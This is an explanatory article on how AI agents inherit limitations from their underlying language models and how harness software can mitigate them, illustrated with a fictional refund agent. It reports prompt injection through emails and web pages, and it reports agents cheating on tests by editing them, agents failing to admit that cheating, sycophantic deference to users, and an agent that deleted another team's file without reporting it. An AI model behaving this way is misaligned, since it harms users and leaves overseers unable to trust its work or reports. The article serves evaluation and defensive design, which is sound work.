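# How AI agents inherit the limitations of their language models, and how to evaluate a model before building on it

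## What an agent is made of and what it takes from its model

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that its text can trigger actions such as searching a database, editing a file or making a payment. This software, called the harness (or often "scaffold"), gives the model a task and a list of tools, runs the tool calls in the model's output, and feeds the results back for another round. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, as do many customer-service agents.

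The organisation that deploys an agent usually did not train the model inside it. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and sells access to it, and a builder chooses a model and makes an agent with it. The builder inherits weaknesses from the developer's training and has to work out which of them will show up once the model can take actions such as issuing payments.

### How a language model produces text

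Developers train a model in two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the first stage, pre-training, as exposure to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the exercise is prediction. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls next-token prediction the fundamental training objective of modern language models. For a text of n tokens, training pushes up this average:

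(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

The average is high when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that come next in the text. The formula does not measure whether the text is true. If a training text says a shop's refund window is 60 days when the actual window is 30, the model scores better for predicting 60.

The second stage, post-training, trains the model further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a simplified version, in which post-training adjusts the token probabilities learned in pre-training to favour tokens with a higher estimated reward, while staying close to the original distribution. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues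 (2026) credit much of the competence of current agents to reinforcement learning on multi-step plans and tool use. Some of an agent's apparent skill is therefore already in the model when the builder gets it.

The finished model still outputs probabilities. To produce text, software samples one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the next token is a refund amount, and the model assigns 98% probability to the correct figure and 1% to a particular wrong one. Over 1,000 identical requests, about ten customers would get that wrong figure.

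Builders can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Even at zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the output often varies. In the post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI lab Thinking Machines reports giving an open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He traces the variation to the server's workload. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which its chips add up rounded numbers, and the tiny numerical differences that result can change which of two closely matched tokens is chosen. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

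One successful run of an agent is only one of many possible runs, so it doesn't show that the agent is reliable. Repeatability wouldn't show that either, because a perfectly repeatable model can repeat a mistake.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model instead produces a tool call, which is structured text with the name of a tool and the values to run it with. The call has no effect until the harness acts on it.

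Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles the model's entire input, called the context, from instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message. Each piece has a role, and the roles are ranked so that the builder's instructions should outweigh the user's. The model then generates tokens, which form either a message to the user or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends the updated context back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message without a tool call.

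Bolin points out that each new input in this cycle begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the model produced in the second round, right or wrong, is still part of its input in the tenth. But every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction. Any detail lost in compaction can no longer affect what the model does.

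The harness is thus a good deal more than a wrapper. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, divide it into six parts. In a customer-service agent these would be:

- the code that turns a database row into text for the model
- the code that selects what enters the context
- the loop itself, with its rules for stopping and retrying
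- the link from tool calls to real systems, such as the payment provider
- the stored history of the conversation and of past actions
- the checks and permissions that can reject a tool call

The model and the harness are also less separate than they appear in this list. Anthropic publishes definitions for common tools, such as one for editing files, and recommends them over custom equivalents. It trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly those definitions, so Claude calls these tools more reliably. A builder who changes a tool's format in the harness can therefore change how often the model calls the tool incorrectly.

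### One refund, step by step

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop, for example, reads an order record, applies the shop's refund policy and issues a payment. Such agents are a standard test case. *τ-bench* (2024), an agent benchmark (a fixed set of multi-step tasks that scores model and harness together), includes a retail setting with databases of users, products and orders, lookup tools, and a tool that transfers the customer to a person. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which uses the benchmark's successor, distinguishes tools that only read data from tools that change it, and tasks where the agent must refuse from tasks where it must act. A refund agent needs to handle both kinds of tool and both kinds of task.

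The shop below is fictional. Its policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, for the amount the customer paid, to the original card, and only after the customer has agreed to the amount.

| Step | What happens | Which part does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts the policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's request (headphones, order 4471) into the context | Harness |
| 2 | Outputs a tool call to look up order 4471 | Model |
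| 3 | Queries the database and appends the record: list price $120, paid $96 after a discount, delivered 21 days ago | Harness |
| 4 | Outputs a message: the order qualifies for $96 back to the original card; does the customer agree? | Model |
| 5 | Shows the message, waits, and appends the customer's "yes" | Harness |
| 6 | Outputs a tool call to refund $96 on order 4471 | Model |
| 7 | Sends the refund to the payment system and appends the confirmation | Harness |
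| 8 | Outputs a closing message to the customer | Model |

The money moves at step 7, and the harness moves it. But the figure of $96 comes from the model, and so does the finding that the order qualifies, which required comparing 21 days with 30 and choosing the price paid over the list price. This particular harness checks neither. (Another builder might compute both in ordinary code and leave only the conversation to the model. The result would still be a refund agent, with much less riding on the model's arithmetic.)

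### What Microsoft means by "inherits"

Microsoft sells Foundry Agent Service, a cloud product for building and running agents, and publishes a transparency note on what the service can do and where it fails. In the current note, from 2026, Microsoft says that the service works with a variety of models and that "the overall system inherits the limitations specific to those models". It tells builders to "carefully evaluate the model to understand its limitations" before they select one.

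An inherited limitation is a weakness of the model that appears in the behaviour of an agent built on it. Reid and colleagues list several candidates, including fabricated answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording. For example, suppose a model tends to confuse list prices with prices paid when it answers questions about order records. If a refund agent built on that model refunds the list price, it has inherited the limitation.

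Microsoft made the same statement and gave the same advice in the 2025 version of the note, when the product was called Azure AI Agent Service. The 2026 version drops a section on a catalogue of sample agents and adds tools that operate a computer through its screen, automate a web browser and connect to other agents. These tools increase the number of things that a model's mistake could affect. The note warns that errors of judgment by the AI in the browser tool could compromise users' accounts, including financial ones.

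Microsoft gives no figure for how much of a model's weakness reaches the agent, and it doesn't attribute every failure to the model. Its list of limitations also includes misconfigured or unavailable tools, and agents with too many tools. In October 2026 Microsoft introduced a ready-made harness for the service, explaining that a model can reason about a task but that completing it requires the right context, tools and execution environment. This suggests that although an agent "inherits" limitations from its model, the choice of model alone doesn't determine how well the agent works.

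### What becomes of a weakness inside an agent

Reid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in multi-agent systems: single-agent failures that spread or grow, and new failures that only interaction produces. A similar distinction applies within a single agent, between the model and its harness, if we add a third category for model weaknesses that the harness stops.

An agent inherits some of its model's weaknesses unchanged. For example, a customer asks the refund agent about gifts, and the model outputs a 60-day gift window that appears nowhere in the policy. The harness has no tool to run, so it shows the text, and the customer gets the same false answer the bare model would have given. Air Canada's chatbot made this kind of error when it cited a nonexistent reduced-fare policy for bereaved passengers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal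 rejected that defence and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recounts.

A mistake of the same size can do more damage when the model's output is an action. This amplification comes from the action itself and from later steps that build on it. Suppose that at step 6 the model outputs the list price, $120, instead of $96. In a chat window somebody may still correct the number, but the refund agent pays it out, and the shop is $24 short before anyone has looked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same reason for expecting more harm from agents' failures: people have fewer chances to intervene. The mistake also stays in the context. If the customer then returns a second item from the order, the model's next calculation starts from a history in which $120 has already been refunded.

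A harness can also block the error. Before contacting the payment system, it compares the $120 in the tool call with the $96 paid in the order record and returns an error message to the model. No money moves, and the model can try again with the error message in its context, though it remains as prone to the confusion as before. This check is easy because the right answer is in a database field. No field records whether the headphones in a customer's photograph have a manufacturing fault or were dropped. For such decisions, the builder may have to rely on human review, which Microsoft suggests for high-stakes tasks.

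Some failures don't show in any single answer. Suppose the model skips the question at step 4. It looks up the order, requests a refund of $96 to the right card, and tells the customer afterwards. Each output is correct on its own, and so is the final state of the database, but the agent has broken the policy because the customer never agreed to the refund. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, takes up this problem from *τ-bench* and scores the process separately from the outcome. A model-only test, which scores answers without tools or a loop, would not reveal the fault even if the refund question for order 4471 were repeated many times.

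The loop can also affect refusals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models used as chatbots. A builder who sees a model reject a fraudulent claim in a chat window therefore has only weak evidence that the refund agent will reject one too.

Strictly speaking, only the weaknesses that pass into the agent or grow there are inherited limitations. A weakness that the harness blocks is still in the model and can reappear in the agent when someone rewrites the harness. The skipped confirmation is harder to classify, because it depends on the model's behaviour but exists only as a sequence of steps.

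Guo and colleagues ask whether the main limit on an agent's performance is the model, the harness (the software around the model), or the coupling between them. One view is that the model sets the agent's limits, because every judgment the agent acts on starts as the model's output. Another is that the harness can make up for the model's weaknesses by supplying what the model lacks and catching its errors. A third is that the model and harness affect each other so much that only tests of the assembled agent can show its limits.

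## The view that the model sets the agent's limits

This view is older than today's agents. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) used the name "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. When many products rely on a few such models, improving one model can improve every product built on it, but faults spread the same way. They wrote that "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream."

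In 2021, adapting a model often meant training it further on examples of the new task, which changes the model and can correct some of its faults. Agent builders usually skip this step. The refund agent runs on the model as the developer released it, with instructions and tools added, so the model still has the faults it had at release.

Microsoft applies the idea to its Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency FAQs* list six "LLM-inherited limitations" (an LLM is a large language model):

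- biases from the training data
- limited understanding of the real world
- reasoning that outsiders can't inspect
- harmful content
- fabricated content
- usefulness to people who want to do harm

A separate list covers the framework's own limitations, among them the unintended consequences of letting agents change things through tool calls.

As with its agent service, Microsoft attributes only some of the limitations to the model. The same FAQs state that accuracy and safety depend on the model provider and the application. The six items mostly describe bad text, as a list for a chatbot would. They omit prompt injection, deference to the user and cheating on tests, which all matter more once a model can act.

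### One harness, several models

If the view is right, swapping the model while keeping the harness fixed should greatly change the agent's performance. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) reports such a comparison on KAMI, a benchmark run by Roig's company, Kamiwaza AI. KAMI's tasks are office work with files, spreadsheets and databases. Every model gets the same 29 tools, the same temperature setting and at most 20 rounds. IBM's Granite 4 Small scored 58.5%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 74.6%, and DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 92.2%.

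The most useful comparison is between V3.1 and its predecessor, DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture but scored only 59.4%. Roig attributes the difference of almost 33 points to post-training, because DeepSeek had trained V3.1 for agent work. Size explains much less, since V3 has about 20 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Granite but scored about the same.

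Roig read 900 traces, which are complete records of the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, to find out how runs failed. The traces covered ten tasks, each run 30 times with Granite, Llama and V3.1. Four patterns recurred across the models: they acted before checking, replaced missing items with plausible substitutes, let irrelevant data distract them, and lost control of long runs through malformed tool calls and loops. These patterns show how a model's weaknesses appear once it has tools. They are more useful than the exact rates, because Roig worked out the categories while reading and all three models date from 2025.

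### Fabrication and overconfidence

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by what the model was given. Part of the cause is the training objective, which rewards probable text whether or not it is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) add a second cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. A developer who trains towards such scores will get a model that guesses confidently, since it gets no points for admitting ignorance or expressing doubt.

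In an agent, the guess can end up inside a tool call. On KAMI's spreadsheet tasks, Granite repeatedly tried to run program files that did not exist, with names like "analyze.py". It sometimes recovered after an error message. In other runs, it created database tables, filled them with a few invented rows and calculated its answer from those. Even if the arithmetic was correct, the result was worthless, and someone who saw only the final file could not tell.

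V3.1 made a subtler mistake. One task asked for figures on several companies, some of which were not in the database, so the correct figure for those was zero. In some runs V3.1 found that a company was missing but reported the figures of one with a similar name instead. Roig attributes this to training for helpfulness. A refund agent that did the same with a mistyped order number might choose the closest real order and refund the wrong customer.

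V3.1 could do better with a hint. Its average success rose from 53% to 88% when the task included a hint to inspect the database's structure first and to answer zero for missing companies. With a similar hint on a simpler database task, Granite went from 13 successes in 30 to 30 in 30. People who think the harness matters most can fairly cite this result. But the builder had to know about the weakness to write the hint, and most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the hint did not cover.

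Overconfidence matters because many builders want an agent to pass difficult cases to a person, which works only if the model's output shows its doubt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, put simple questions to 18 models and used one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to label the wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge model gave lower figures, but the companies ranked in the same order. The correct answers were not labelled, so the models that hedged more on wrong answers may hedge just as often on correct ones. Even so, on these questions, sending a case to a person whenever the model sounded unsure would have missed most of the errors from each company's models.

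### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. A payment system doesn't carry out instructions that a customer types into the "comments" field. A language model has no such barrier, because it receives everything in its context as one sequence of tokens. Markers show which tokens come from the builder, the user or a tool, but the model's tendency to prioritize the builder's instructions is learned in post-training and sometimes fails.

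Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A model without tools can only produce bad text as a result, but the refund agent could make a payment or reveal another customer's address. Microsoft notes that prompt injection ranks first on the list of LLM risks kept by OWASP, a software security non-profit.

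Models differ widely in how well they resist injection attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publishes results on 17 safety benchmarks, including one for injection. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a success rate of 94.3% in a test with 15 attempts. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on the injection benchmark, although they trail OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on cheating. So a builder whose agent reads strangers' emails might sensibly choose a different model from one whose agent works unsupervised on code.

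### Long and cluttered contexts

For each token it produces, a model computes how much weight to give every earlier token in its context. It learns how to distribute that weight during training, but irrelevant text can still receive some of it. A model with a context window of a million tokens can therefore take in a lot of text but may still miss the one relevant line.

Unneeded information can cause errors even in a short context. One KAMI task asked for the revenue from a category of products and gave the model a database of six tables, only three of which it needed. The order amounts were already revenue figures, so the model only had to add them up. In 10 of 30 runs, V3.1 instead multiplied them by a price column it found in one of the unneeded tables. The model's input at the start of a KAMI task is typically under 3,000 tokens, so length is unlikely to be the cause. V3.1 scored 34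 points higher than Granite overall but was no better at ignoring the unneeded column. Granite failed the same task 11 times, but in four of those runs it gave up because it thought a table was missing, so it made V3.1's mistake at most seven times.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSEYARENA*, tested agents on much longer tasks, with up to 200 steps. The agent has to discover hidden rules by trial and error. In one environment, it has to turn on a set of lights, and each switch may affect other lights too. The other environments involve trading shares, running a power grid and installing software packages that conflict with one another. The best model in the study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, solved 44% of the light puzzles on average, against 82% for people. On the power grid it did slightly better than people, at 30% against 25%.

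Xu and colleagues then read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and recorded the causes, often more than one per run:

| What went wrong | Runs (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives | 38 |
| Gathered the relevant information but failed to use it later | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions despite negative feedback | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

The low count for planning is surprising because people often assume agents plan badly. A further experiment is consistent with this result. When Xu and colleagues gave the models the hidden rules of the light puzzle, the leading models solved nearly all the puzzles. They could reason from rules but were poor at finding them. This weakness would hardly affect the refund agent, whose rules are in a written policy, but it would matter a lot for an agent working in an old, undocumented company database.

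The 27 memory failures are weaker evidence about the model because the harness may have caused some of them. To save space, the harness kept the record of actions and feedback but removed the model's reasoning from earlier steps. Gemini may have reached a conclusion at step 20 and no longer had access to it at step 60. Google has since released the Gemini 4 models, so the counts are a guide to kinds of failure rather than to current rates.

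Repeated invalid actions also occurred in KAMI. In one run, Granite left the closing brace off a tool call and received an error message saying the call was invalid. It tried 19 more times without adding the brace, probably because each failed call stayed in the context and made another call of the same form more likely.

### Languages and groups of people

Models learn from existing text, and there is far more of it in English than in Swahili, for example. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models on the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with plenty of training text and those with little. The software that cuts text into tokens adds to the disadvantage because it tends to split less common languages into more pieces, so the same conversation takes up more of the context window and costs more to process.

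For a refund agent, this could mean that two customers with identical orders get different decisions. The model has to match a complaint in another language against a policy written in English. If it misreads "arrived broken" as "stopped working", it may apply the wrong clause and refuse a refund it would have granted for the same complaint in English. The builder may never hear about the mistake, because the customer sees an ordinary refusal.

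Differences between groups can appear within one language too. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models were more likely to match speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Those models are now old, and matching people to jobs differs from paying refunds. But the experiment tested decisions about people, so it is closer to an agent's work than a test of whether a chatbot uses offensive words.

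An overall accuracy figure can easily hide this weakness. If 5% of customers write in a language where the model is wrong 20 percentage points more often, the overall error rate rises by only one point.

### Deference to the user

Post-training rewards outputs that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement to correction. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the user believes or wants. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that the shop's policy allows 60 days and that a colleague confirmed it last week. A sycophantic model accepts the claim, even though the 30-day policy is in its context, and the agent issues the refund. The model may also fabricate a reason to agree.

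Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's sycophancy benchmark. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* offers rougher evidence from everyday use. It collects public complaints about agents, sorted by a language model. Of 3,607 reported incidents, 328 involved sycophancy and 622 involved destructive actions such as deletions. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the runs that went well, so the figures don't measure how often agents defer. Sycophancy may also be underreported, because people notice a deleted folder at once but may see nothing to complain about when an agent agrees with them too readily.

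### Shortcuts that satisfy the test

Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass a check, but the check only approximates what the developer wants. If a coding task counts as done when its tests pass, a model can earn the reward by editing the tests instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a model that earned rewards through such shortcuts in training may also try them once deployed. If the refund agent's instructions stressed the number of cases closed per hour, it might mark unresolved cases as resolved, since that is the quickest way to close them.

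The behaviour can arise in an ordinary set-up. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one of them, as Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The rates as of early December 2026 range from almost never to most of the time:

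| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the uncertainty is wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, it ranges from 1.2% to 7.8% of runs. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance, and two of Google's models differ by more than 50 points. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

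Asking an agent whether it cheated does little to solve the problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Forbidding cheating works better, but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four of the models cheated more when told not to. These results would be expected if the model sets the agent's limits, because an instruction can only work through its effect on the model.

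### What a good average hides

Most published scores give the share of questions that a model answers correctly on one try. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to show what such scores leave out. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Some questions require the model to follow a simple rule or rearrange a string of letters. More than half include an image, such as a photograph of coffee mugs in which the model has to count those without steam. The models were tested without tools or a harness, so the errors come from the models themselves.

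Each model answered every question six times. From these answers Kelly and colleagues estimated pass^4, the chance that four attempts at the same question all succeed. If c of the six answers are correct, this is the number of ways to pick four correct answers divided by the number of ways to pick any four:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

With five correct answers out of six, the model's accuracy on a single attempt is 83%, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The main score is even stricter because it multiplies the pass^4 values of the four questions in a group, which gives the chance of getting all 16 attempts right.

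The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter consistency score they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The ranking at the top hardly changed, but the gaps between models widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. A builder who compared only single-try scores would think the two were close.

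Errors also need different treatment depending on whether they persist when the model tries again. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on one try and had a 97.9% chance of at least one success in four tries, because it failed the same few questions nearly every time. For Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 68.7% and 83.6%, so many of its errors did not recur on every try. A harness that retries after detecting an error could help the weaker model a good deal but would do very little for the stronger one.

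About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning time helped mainly with other kinds of errors. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. If the refund agent has to judge from a photograph whether a pair of headphones is damaged, paying for extra reasoning may not help much.

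These scores are lower than they would be on randomly chosen easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed. Individual testers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. But people and models fail on different kinds of questions. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and were good at counting objects and reading text in images, where models are weak. A builder who tests only the parts of a job that look hard may therefore miss the model's weaknesses.

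### Whether the next model will remove the limits

An obvious reply is that all of these weaknesses are temporary. If the model sets the limits and models keep improving, a builder could simply wait, or build now and swap in a better model later. For some weaknesses the record supports this. These are successive models from the same developer on the same test:

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model | Source |
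|---|---|---|---|
| Score on KAMI's office tasks | DeepSeek V3: 59.4% | DeepSeek V3.1: 92.2% | Roig |
| All 16 attempts correct | Claude Fable 5.1: 49.7% | Claude Fable 5.2: 73.7% | Kelly and colleagues |
| All 16 attempts correct | GPT-6 Astra: 83.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 92.4% | Kelly and colleagues |
| The same, visual questions only | GPT-6 Astra: 73.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 90.2% | Kelly and colleagues |
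| The same, reasoning and language only | GPT-6 Astra: 88.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 88.9% | Kelly and colleagues |
| Cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% | Faisal |

Tool use, consistency and vision have improved quickly, though vision remains the largest source of errors. But GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor on reasoning and language. That category has only 18 groups of questions, so a small change could go unnoticed. It includes questions about events that never happened and about what a speaker means but doesn't say. Across the whole exam, 8% of wrong answers came from a related fault, in which the model accepted a false premise or answered the well-known version of a puzzle despite a change to a key detail. An agent would make the same mistake if it handled a customer's unusual refund request as the usual kind.

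Cheating has not fallen steadily. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's rates for three successive OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences of that size could be chance. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before, according to the news site Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios is much lower than AISI's rates, but the comparison doesn't show how much OpenAI's models have changed, because Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks and AISI's were attempts to break into systems.

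According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI says cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, and not just on the model's capability. CyberScoop adds that more advanced models were no more likely to cheat, though they may learn to do it more effectively. If this is right, general progress won't remove the weakness by itself, and the next release may be better or worse depending on whether its developer worked on the problem.

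Prompt injection is different again because models receive instructions and data in the same stream of tokens. The best models now resist it much better than the worst. But as long as instructions and data share a stream, this resistance is learned, so developers can reduce the failure rate but cannot guarantee that it is zero.

A newer model can also be worse at the settings a builder uses. The *Humanity's First Exam* scores in the table come from each model's highest tested reasoning effort, but a builder may choose low effort because it is cheaper and faster. Kelly and colleagues found that at low effort GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 points of consistency, which left it at about 81%, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost 18 to 20 points, which left it at 72% to 74%. A builder who switched from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and stayed at low effort would have got a less consistent agent, even though GPT-6.2 Astra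 is the better model.

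## The view that surrounding software can make up for the model's weaknesses

Builders can rarely modify the model they use, but they control the software around it, called the harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that for long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the choice of model. They support this with an experiment in which changing the harness affected scores more than switching models did, and with an argument about how the agent loop works.

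### The model sees only what the harness shows it

In Zhang and colleagues' argument, each round of the agent loop has two steps. The state is everything the harness holds about the task, and the model sees only the context built from it:

action = sample from model(context built from state)

new state = harness(state, action, result of action)

The model has no part in the second step. It can use an earlier round only if the harness includes it in the context, and it can respond to a failed payment only if the harness reports the failure. Guo and colleagues make the related point that choosing what enters the context improves the input to each step, but detecting errors and recovering from them requires feedback.

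Zhang and colleagues name three quantities that determine whether an agent stays reliable over a long task:

- Stability: on average, no step takes the agent further from its goal. A refund agent that misreads an error, apologises for a refund it never made and then tries to reverse it is unstable.
- Context drift: the speed at which information that matters for the task leaves the context. After 40 messages, for example, the 30-day rule may no longer be there.
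- Control lag: the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the model receiving the correction. If the payment system rejects a refund at step 7 and the model learns of it at step 10, the agent may already have told the customer that the money is coming.

They regard all three as properties of the harness. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that the response to a mistake depends on the harness.

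The definitions don't quite support this view. Whether a step brings the agent closer to its goal depends partly on the action, which comes from the model. Granite kept repeating its malformed tool call on KAMI despite prompt feedback. Zhang and colleagues could reply that a better harness would have broken the loop. Their most complete harness detects repeated actions and can return the agent to an earlier saved state. This would have removed some of the failed calls from the context, which might well have helped Granite.

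Context drift is formally defined as the statistical distance between the current context and the initial one, but that distance also grows when the agent looks up an order record it needs. Zhang and colleagues propose a more practical measure, the share of task-relevant files, tests and constraints still in the context at each step. They did not measure any of the three quantities in their experiment, so the quantities explain how a harness could matter but not how much it does.

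### What a harness can do for the refund agent

The simplest measure is to check each tool call before running it. A format check rejects a call with a missing brace, or with text where the amount should be, but it would accept the list price of $120 instead of the price paid. The harness therefore also needs to check the amount against the order record. A safer design has the model output only the order number and uses ordinary code to look up the price paid.

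Retrieval supplies facts that the model would otherwise produce from memory. A model has probably seen many refund policies in training, so its most probable answer about returning a gift may come from another shop's policy. The harness can search the shop's own policy and put the matching clause in the context. On long tasks, it can also search the agent's history. The two stronger harnesses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment ranked older steps by keyword and returned the top five to the context. But a model can still misuse the right text when it has it, as V3.1 did with KAMI's revenue figures.

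The same two harnesses capped the context at about 32,000 tokens and summarised older steps. This is risky for the refund agent because a summary might shorten "yes, refund $96 to my card" to "the customer asked about a refund". The harness can avoid this by saving the customer's agreement, with the amount and the time, in a record that it never summarises.

The harness can check the result of an action. For example, before the agent sends its closing message, the harness can read the payment system's record to confirm that $96 went to the original card. In Zhang and colleagues' logs, coding agents with a weaker harness sometimes treated a failed command, or a test run that had selected no tests, as useful evidence. The fullest harness flagged such cases, and the same models could then correct them.

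Permissions limit the damage when a wrong call gets through. The refund tool can reject any amount above the price paid and any card other than the original. But several payments can each stay under a per-call limit and exceed it together. *Trident* (2026) presents a secure agent design that prevents this with rules that count calls and store values from earlier ones. One rule allows a single payment of up to $5,000, and only to the account in the vendor's record. A similar rule for the refund agent would allow one refund per item, and only to the card in the order record.

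Rules can also cover the order of steps. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before any of it runs. It converts the plan into a map of possible paths, and a verification program searches for a path that breaks a rule. If the program finds one, the model gets a description of the problem and can repair the plan. One of the rules, for a computer security team, forbids cutting a machine off from the network until a separate step has confirmed the machine. A similar rule would prevent the skipped confirmation at step 4 by blocking the refund agent from calling the refund tool until the harness has stored the customer's agreement.

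For payments and other acts that are hard to reverse, the harness can wait for a person's approval. But someone who sees mostly legitimate requests may start approving all of them. In one set of *Trident*'s tests, every run contained an attack, yet only 5.7% to 8.8% of the approval requests showed the attacker's action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of requests by letting a person vouch for a source. If an email lists ten jobs, the person approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if they overlook a hidden instruction in the email, they approve that too.

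### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the data

Prompt injection is a hard test for this view because it exploits a weakness in the model itself. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, rather than trying to fix that weakness.

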